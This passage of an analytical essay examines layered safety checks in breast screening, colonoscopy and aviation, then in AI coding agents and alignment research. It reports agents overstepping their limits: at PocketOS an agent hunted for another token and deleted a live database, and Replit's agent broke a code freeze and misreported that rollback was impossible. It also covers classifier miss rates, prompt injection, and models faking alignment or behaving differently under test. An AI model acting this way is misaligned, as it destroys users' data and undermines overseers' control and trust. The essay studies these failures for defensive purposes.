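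None of this shows that a second person is useless. The usual second check mostly repeats the first, and nurses do it amid interruptions, heavy workloads and a shortage of colleagues. The relevant standard for software that would replace it is the human check's actual miss rate, which may be far higher than the written procedure suggests.

### One radiologist in place of two

Breast screening offers the best evidence on removing a human check, because Swedish researchers removed one in a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms, but German data cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* show that double reading found only about 70% of cancers.

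The trial is called MASAI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, AI software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10:

- With a score from 1 to 9, one radiologist read the images. The second reading was gone.
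- With a score of 10, two radiologists read them, as before. This applied to 7.2% of examinations.
- If the software failed to give a score, the examination went through ordinary double reading.

The trial therefore removed the second radiologist for about 92% of the women in the AI group, but at least one radiologist still read every woman's images. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before turning on the marks. Difficult cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists, and people always decided whether to call a woman back.

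*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

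| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers as a share of all these cancers | 19.5% | 26.2% |

The workload fell by 44%, and the software did not noticeably increase false alarms. The last row gives the nearest available figure to a joint miss rate. It is imperfect because some interval cancers start growing after the screening, and some cancers that the radiologists missed may not come to light within two years.

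The drop in interval cancers from 93 to 82 could easily be chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the data ruled out any increase above 18%. So the trial shows that removing most second readings did not make interval cancers much more common.

The difference between 19.5% and 26.2% is statistically significant. However, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the other 65 or so were probably cancers that the next round would have found, or that would never have caused problems, and treating the second kind does harm. It is reassuring that the additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones and that the number of the least aggressive early growths did not rise. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not set out to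 measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

The benefit may also depend on the type of cancer. In the AI group, screening found more of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which are often subtle on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, but the overall miss rate can improve even when the miss rate for certain cancers gets worse.

The trial tested several changes together. The software chose who got a second reading, influenced the radiologists through its scores and marked suspicious areas, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of replacing a radiologist with software. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to doing so. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04), and AI alone found nearly as many (0.98). But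 two radiologists still read every woman's images, and the researchers compared the combinations afterwards. ScreenTrustCAD therefore couldn't show how radiologists behave when they know that the second reader is gone, which MASAI did test.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

MASAI measured how people perform with the software running. Hospitals also need to know how they perform without it, because software can break down or go out of use. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The software there marks possible polyps on the screen during a bowel examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a growth that may turn into cancer.

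The clinics introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. This explanation agrees with the laboratory studies of automation bias, and if it is right, the effect appeared within months.

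But much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four clinics used the free capacity to work through their waiting lists. Their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in a similar period. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were partly due to luck.

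The third row of the table is a reason to suspect that these other changes affected the detection rate. In randomised trials, such software raised the rate by about 8 percentage points on average. If the software had been the only change, the rate with AI on should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in those trials were also performing worse than usual without AI, which made the software look better than it was. Both explanations fit the Polish data.

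Loss of skill in the strict sense seems the least likely cause. The researchers argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change over a few months. They use this argument to dismiss other effects of time, but it also counts against the word "deskilling" in their title. Reduced attention could appear that quickly, and would call for a different remedy from lost skill. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were too rare for a study of this size to rule out a meaningful difference.

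The study is best read as a warning that clinics should keep measuring doctors' unaided performance after they introduce AI. A trial that assigned some doctors to AI and others to ordinary practice during the same months would avoid most of these problems.

### Airliners

Airlines have the largest denominator for calculating accident rates, with about 35 million jet flights in 2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) divides jets into four generations and calculates fatal accident rates over ten-year periods. It counts an accident as fatal if anyone dies or is seriously injured.

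| Generation | In service from | New equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warning | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computer-controlled flight with built-in limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

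The table cannot show how much of this improvement came from the equipment, because the first two rows describe much earlier decades than the last two. Over that time, airlines also trained crews to question one another and share information, regulators became more effective, and companies set up formal systems to manage risks, all of which Airbus lists as causes too. Older jets may also fly in harder conditions. Crikey, an Australian news site, commented on an earlier edition that old aircraft often operate where airports are poorer and regulation is weak.

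Ground-collision warning allows a more specific test. It addresses accidents in which the crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into a mountain or the sea. The modern version compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the terrain, and sounds an alarm if the ground is too close. The pilots still navigate as before, and the warning is an added layer. It can catch their mistake because it doesn't depend on where they think they are.

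Over the last 20 years, the rate of fatal accidents of this type fell by 94%. The share of flights with both terrain warning and a navigation computer rose from 68% to 99%. Suppose this equipment prevents 87% of such accidents, which is the difference Airbus found between the second and third generations. If the rate without the equipment is 1, the average rate should have changed like this:

before: 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.13 ≈ 0.41

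after: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.13 ≈ 0.14

That is a fall of about two-thirds, so the spread of the equipment would explain much, but not all, of the improvement. The estimate is rough because the accident rates are ten-year averages and the 87% probably includes some effects of better training and regulation.

Fourth-generation jets go further and let software override the pilot. If a pilot pulls the nose up too far, the computer limits the movement to prevent a stall. Fatal accidents from loss of control are 91% rarer in these jets than in the third generation. This is evidence that limiting a person's authority can improve safety, though the comparison is also between newer and older aircraft. The 737 MAX, whose software overpowered its pilots because of one bad sensor, counts as third generation in these figures, although it entered service almost 30 years after the first fourth-generation jet.

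Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The analysis also leaves out the June 2025 Boeing 787 crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined its cause. Fourth-generation jets have made about 293 million flights since 1988, so a rate of 0.04 per million over the last ten years represents at most about a dozen fatal accidents, and one more would visibly change the rate.

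### When replacing a check was safe

MASAI is the only case above in which researchers removed a skilled human check for a large, randomly chosen group and then counted the dangerous cases that were missed. They could do this partly because Swedish registries record cancers that appear later. Most hospitals that replace a check have no comparable record of failures.

In MASAI, one radiologist read every screening exam, and a second read only those the software rated as highest risk. Norwegian data show why every exam still needed a radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. If the software alone had cleared every woman with a lower score, it would have missed about one in eight of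 the cancers that radiologists found.

The Swedish researchers also kept the old method running beside the new one, and checked the results of the first 80,000 women for safety before analysing the whole trial. If detection had fallen, two radiologists would still have checked the scans of half the women. The Pittsburgh hospital had no such fallback when it changed its whole ordering system within a week. Introducing ground-collision warnings required less caution, because pilots kept doing their job and the main new risk was false alarms.

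A hospital that adopts the Swedish method can't assume that its miss rate will stay at the trial's level. A newer version of the software gives the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to no more of the interval cancers than the older version did. Radiologists may also read differently as they get used to reading alone. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and they will need to detect any rise in the miss rate without a control group.

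Having a second radiologist read a small random sample of the single-read examinations would probably reveal few missed cancers. If the Norwegian percentages apply, about 45 of MASAI's 82 interval cancers came from the roughly 49,000 women with a single reading. A 2% sample would cover about 980 of these women and include about one of those cancers, which the second radiologist might also miss. Regions therefore have to keep counting interval cancers, and a mistake in the new procedure could take two years to show up. Adding old mammograms with known cancers to the radiologists' ordinary work would give a much faster warning.

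## AI agents in use: incidents and records of human approval

Evidence about AI agents in use comes mostly from people who have written about losing a database to an agent, and from employees of companies that sell agents, who have measured how customers supervise them. Both groups have an interest in how the evidence is presented, and neither has a record like a cancer registry that would reveal failures nobody noticed.

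### PocketOS, layer by layer

PocketOS makes business software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, says that an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single API call to Railway, which hosted them. "It took 9 seconds," he wrote in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Some reports give the date as "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

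A trade report in the AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), describes an agent doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent's credentials did not match, so it searched the code and found a token in an unrelated file. A token is a long password that lets a program give instructions to a service. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

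| Layer | What it was supposed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Keep the agent from running destructive commands without approval | The agent ran one |
| Token permissions | Let the token manage web domains, the job PocketOS created it for | The token gave access to the whole account |
| Separate test and live systems | Confine mistakes to the test copy | The token worked on both |
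| Confirmation | Give a person time to refuse or undo a deletion | Railway's website did this, but its programming interface deleted the volume at once |
| PocketOS's backups | Restore lost data | They disappeared from view with the volume |
| Railway's offsite backups | Restore data after a disaster at Railway | They were out of the agent's reach |

Few of the five apparent layers before the last one at PocketOS would count under the rules of layer of protection analysis. A written instruction is meant to prevent the agent's mistakes, but it works only if the agent follows it. The boundary between test and live systems depended entirely on the token. The backups were tied to the volume they were supposed to replace.

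Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the process did not make the choice obvious and the easiest route produced a token with too much access. His account is more specific than the trade report's, which blames Railway for offering no way to limit a token, and is probably right. However, those limits control where a program can act, not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's database.

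### How much PocketOS got back

An early trade report, Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, describes months of lost data and a 30-hour outage at PocketOS. According to the report, the company had gone back to a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that "the customer is back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware reported in a follow-up that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full", and quoted Crane, until then a harsh critic of the company, as confirming the recovery. The reports of permanent loss were out of date within days. Railway is the main source for the claim that every record came back.

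Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He doesn't say which of these Railway used to recover the data. Either way, PocketOS could not see that copy or restore it without Railway's help, so it could not have counted on this layer beforehand.

Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made on its website, and the delay also covers backups. Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough. Abdelwahab claims that "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is fair for deletions through the API, but a database can be lost in other ways. A Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad lost data through a command run inside the database, which a delay on deleting volumes would not have stopped. The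 customer's post, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, cites Abdelwahab's statement, which the customer dates to 29 April, and asks Railway to look for a disaster backup.

### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. News reports widely quoted this "confession", but it is weak evidence of the cause.

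A language model composes its answer from the conversation so far, which by the time the agent apologised included the rules, the deletion and an angry user's question. An apology that goes through the broken rules is a likely response to that conversation, whether or not the rules influenced the agent when it sent the command. The command log is better evidence because it can show that the agent looked for another token and how it used that token, though not why.

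*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that decides whether to allow an agent's actions. Anthropic's engineers hide the agent's own messages from this program because an agent can produce persuasive reasons for a bad action. When they showed the program both those messages and the results of the agent's commands, it missed more real cases of agents going too far.

The confession also suggests a poor remedy. If the cause was disobedience, the obvious response is a sterner instruction, which would strengthen the layer that depends most on the agent. The same Anthropic article, published in March 2026, a month before the PocketOS deletion, lists searching for other tokens after a login error among the agent behaviours that Anthropic's program should block. The weakness was therefore known without anyone having to question the agent.

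### Replit and other cases

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent later wrote that it had panicked. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

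The freeze was an instruction that the software did not enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Both are better than a stricter instruction because they limit what the agent can do. Separation can still fail if it doesn't cover credentials as well as data. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but one token worked in both the test and live environments.

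In 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to confuse real systems with ones that were safe to delete. It erased the live site and a database with years of course records, which he later recovered with help from Amazon's support staff. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes. A second automated check might not have helped if it had used the same faulty record, just as CrowdStrike's validator approved a bad file.

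The layer that keeps an agent away from the outside world can also fail. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in their security tests had reached the systems of outside organisations. Both companies had wrongly assumed that their test environments were isolated.

All three owners got their data back, but this doesn't mean that recovery is usual, because people may be more willing to publicise an accident that ended well.

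### How people use the approval prompt

The simplest human checkpoint for an agent is a prompt that asks the user to approve each action. Claude Code originally asked by default before every command and file change. Users accepted 93% of the prompts according to the March article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 99 of every 100 proposed commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of individual actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

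By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without an approval prompt, and many of those rules would allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Users become less likely to approve each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

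That may be so, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons. An interruption also comes after the agent has started. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but someone watching PocketOS's agent would have had only nine seconds to interrupt it.

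Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions without access to every safeguard or consequence outside the conversation.

Anthropic also had a research company test 1,053 paid software testers by replacing one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a difference that looks like the automation complacency found in the laboratory experiments.

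The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were working on someone else's project, so they had nothing to lose and may not have recognised what the command would destroy. Developers might be more careful with their own live database. But even if they refused dangerous commands four times as often as the testers, they would still miss almost half.

### What replaced the prompt

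On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow. In auto mode, software makes most of the decisions that the prompt used to leave to the user:

1. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because developers can usually undo such edits.
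2. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that reads the user's messages and the proposed action. It first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reconsiders the action with more careful reasoning.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

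A separate program looks for **prompt injection** in the web pages and files that the agent reads. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions for the agent in ordinary-looking content.

The classifier's miss rate depends on the test:

| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases of agents going too far at Anthropic (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send private data outside (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
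| The commands shown to the paid testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company (August) | Not published | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

The 17% miss rate comes from the most realistic cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The rate also partly reflects a choice to block fewer ordinary actions. The quick first answer alone missed only 6.6% of these dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second look cut needless blocks to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had reason to accept this, since users who are constantly interrupted tend to switch the protection off.

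In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite a project's history. The classifier lacked information about the purpose of the request. The user knows that purpose best, and an approval prompt at that moment would at least have put the question to them.

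The test with paid testers also shows how far people and the classifier miss the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of times each caught what the other missed, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have reduced the classifier's misses only from 116 to 110. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, as with the correlated checks in earlier experiments. This result applies to people clicking through a long series of prompts, and doesn't show what a careful engineer would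 add by examining one or two important actions a day.

Anthropic draws a similar distinction. It conceded in its March article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and in its August announcement it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a default mainly affects people who never change it, and some of them will be working on live systems.

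Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions. In one of the company's own near misses, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress, but the classifier stopped it.

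The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that 11% of dangerous commands still get through and asks for more independent confirmation. He is particularly doubtful about prompt injection. None of 720 attempts by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the additional safeguards off, so the test shows very little about what auto mode contributes. Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. At PocketOS, this would have meant not leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it.

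Overcompensation, Sagan's term for taking more risks because a safeguard has been added, is a risk here too, because Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to let agents work unattended for hours. On the testers' commands, the classifier's miss rate was about an eighth of the testers' own, so if agents made eight times as many dangerous attempts, about as many would get through as under the testers' review.

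### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers have another checkpoint after the agent finishes. They submit the change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this review process at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

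The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

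| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold. The number that received a written human comment grew by roughly two-thirds, far less than the total volume. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

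This is one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so it may not be typical. Two broader studies also found limited human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with them. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may be partly due to who uses AI. The review rate for contributors classed as fleet operators fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in projects active throughout.

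*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code they were changing went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. These contributors are less likely to know what else a change might break, so their work would seem to need more review.

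### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found that as human review declined, reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests over the study period. A developer's share of reverts also did not rise after they began using AI. If human review had been preventing many bad changes, one might expect reverts to have become more common.

This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. People tend to notice faults that break a product immediately, and programmers often undo the change that caused them. If human reviewers had been the only thing stopping many such faults, the revert rate should have risen. Perhaps the automated reviews caught them, or the silent approvals had never caught much, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

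A revert appears in the records only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find, and programmers may also prefer to repair them. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. Without records of the underlying problems, He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They did find that, in the next week or two, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

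An increase in rare, serious faults would hardly affect the revert rate. Suppose the company reverts 2% of its changes, and one change in 10,000 contains a fault that could destroy customers' data. If weaker review made such faults ten times as common, the harm could also increase tenfold, but the revert rate would rise only to about 2.1%, even if programmers found and reverted every one.

The share of pull requests that the company merged is an even weaker measure of quality, because lenient reviewers will merge bad changes along with good ones. He and colleagues describe the merged share as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The remaining checks may have stopped more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more of their agents' work.

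## How far the lessons apply to AI systems

The Swiss cheese model comes from industries where equipment changes slowly and harm is usually accidental, but AI safety researchers have adopted it. It now appears in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

### The case for layers

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggested that developers should not rely on any single line of defence. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares layers of AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together prevent many infections although none of them always works. Some of the AI safeguards lie outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials an attacker would need. The report also warns that layers are unlikely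 to be enough, because they protect against accidents and misuse but do less about wider social effects, such as disruption of the labour market.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep both points and add a Swiss cheese diagram. They consider human oversight essential in some safety-critical uses, but say that automation bias and the slowness of human decisions limit what it can do. They define defence in depth as several independent layers. This independence is a goal they have not shown to be met, and the experiments with coding agents and model judges found a good deal of correlation.

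The main argument for applying the Swiss cheese model to AI is that no single safeguard is reliable enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard that stops about 93% of them would still fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times. The figures cover models released up to July 2025, and some newer ones seem to resist better.

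In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn use numbers to show why it matters whether defences fail independently. One technique that fails one time in 100 leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, the risk would be 10%, ten times the risk with the single technique.

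AI companies have so far adopted the terms of layered defence more than its calculations. At least 12 of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several of these frameworks mention defence in depth. But Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation and nuclear power. Without such a limit, an AI company can't use layer of protection analysis to show that it has enough layers.

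### Seven techniques with shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai also tried to work out which AI safety techniques would fail in the same circumstances. They chose seven techniques for alignment, which here means making sure that AI systems do not cause harm:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
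- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- **Amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker models, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, and adjust it.
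- **Scientist AI:** a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost or weaker performance | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
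| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
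| Good behaviour in training turns dangerous in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Dung and Mai judged each of the 49 combinations by argument, drawing on published research, and ran no experiments. For example, they counted extreme ability as a weakness of human feedback, because the method breaks down when people can no longer tell whether a model's answers are true. They did not count collusion as a weakness, because no second AI system takes part in the rating. Some of their judgements are shaky. They list amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but say in the text that it may be prone to both.

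The three techniques that fit most easily into how companies already train models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share five weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have exactly the same six weaknesses. A company that uses all three techniques may therefore have no working layer of defence if, for example, its models learn to pretend.

Debate and representation engineering are a better pair, because only the last condition in the table could make both fail. Dung and Mai call for more research on combining them, though they knew of no leading model trained by debate.

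Cost differs from the other six conditions because a cheap technique can't make up for an expensive one that nobody uses. In theory, Scientist AI and representation engineering share no weaknesses, but if developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI, only representation engineering is left, with both of its weaknesses.

Sharing a weakness also doesn't mean that two techniques' failures are correlated. Dung and Mai count a weakness whenever the chance of failure is more than negligible. They don't estimate how large that chance is, how often two techniques would fail in the same cases, or how likely each condition is.

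Dung and Mai also left out safety tests, monitoring and other controls on finished systems. The omitted controls include the action gates that most resemble classical layers, so the analysis can't show that a company's whole set of defences would fail together. Dung and Mai (2026) have since published the work in conference proceedings and call it exploratory, which seems right. It is most useful as a list of combinations to test.

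### Hazards that look for the holes

Nobody was trying to exploit the faulty tank gauge at Buncefield, but an attacker would look for such weaknesses, and a capable AI system might too. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on an online forum, OscarD (2025) argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer for its weakest point, so adding more weak layers achieves almost nothing against a sufficiently skilled attacker. A commenter, Chris Leong, compares such layers to a line of six children in front of an army tank. OscarD gives the example of a government's hackers, who could get past any number of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs, and concludes that one highly secure layer would be better.

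A joint miss rate is an average over the dangerous cases that happen to come up, but an attacker chooses the case. In the earlier invented example, 6.8% of all cases got past both of the similar checks, but 67% of the hard ones did, so an attacker who had found a hard case would have a 67% chance of success. With the two checks that worked differently, 0.36% of each kind of case got past both, so an attacker would gain nothing by choosing one kind over the other. Layers with different weaknesses therefore help even more against attackers than against accidents, at least until an attacker finds a third kind of case that both layers miss.

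Testing is also harder if the adversary is an AI system. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests. A model that checks other systems might therefore handle planted errors more carefully than real ones. A system can also find a gap in the defences without having hostile aims, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

One reply is that many failures involve no adversary, and layers can work against ordinary error in AI systems as they do elsewhere. The three owners in the previous section who lost data to an agent did so with no attacker involved. Layering is also used in fields where deliberate attacks are a central concern. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) draws on its use in cybersecurity and on the "web of prevention" in biosecurity.

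Layers also make attacks require more effort, as OscarD accepts. A layer that can't stop an attack may still delay or reveal it. If each attempt has a 7% chance of getting past one layer, the attacker needs about ten attempts for an even chance of success. With a second, independent layer of the same quality, the attacker needs about 140, and each attempt gives somebody another chance to notice and close the account. The benefit is smaller if the attacker can find out which layer stopped an attempt, because they can then defeat the layers one at a time.

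Another commenter, zeshen, objects that safety engineers don't use extra layers as an excuse for weak ones. They add a second barrier because even a very good one can fail. OscarD answers that budgets are limited, so money spent on more layers can't go toward strengthening one. Both points are fair, and the objection is probably best read as advice about spending. A developer who fears skilled attackers should keep dangerous tools out of an agent's reach before paying for a third model to judge its actions.

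### Miss rates that expire

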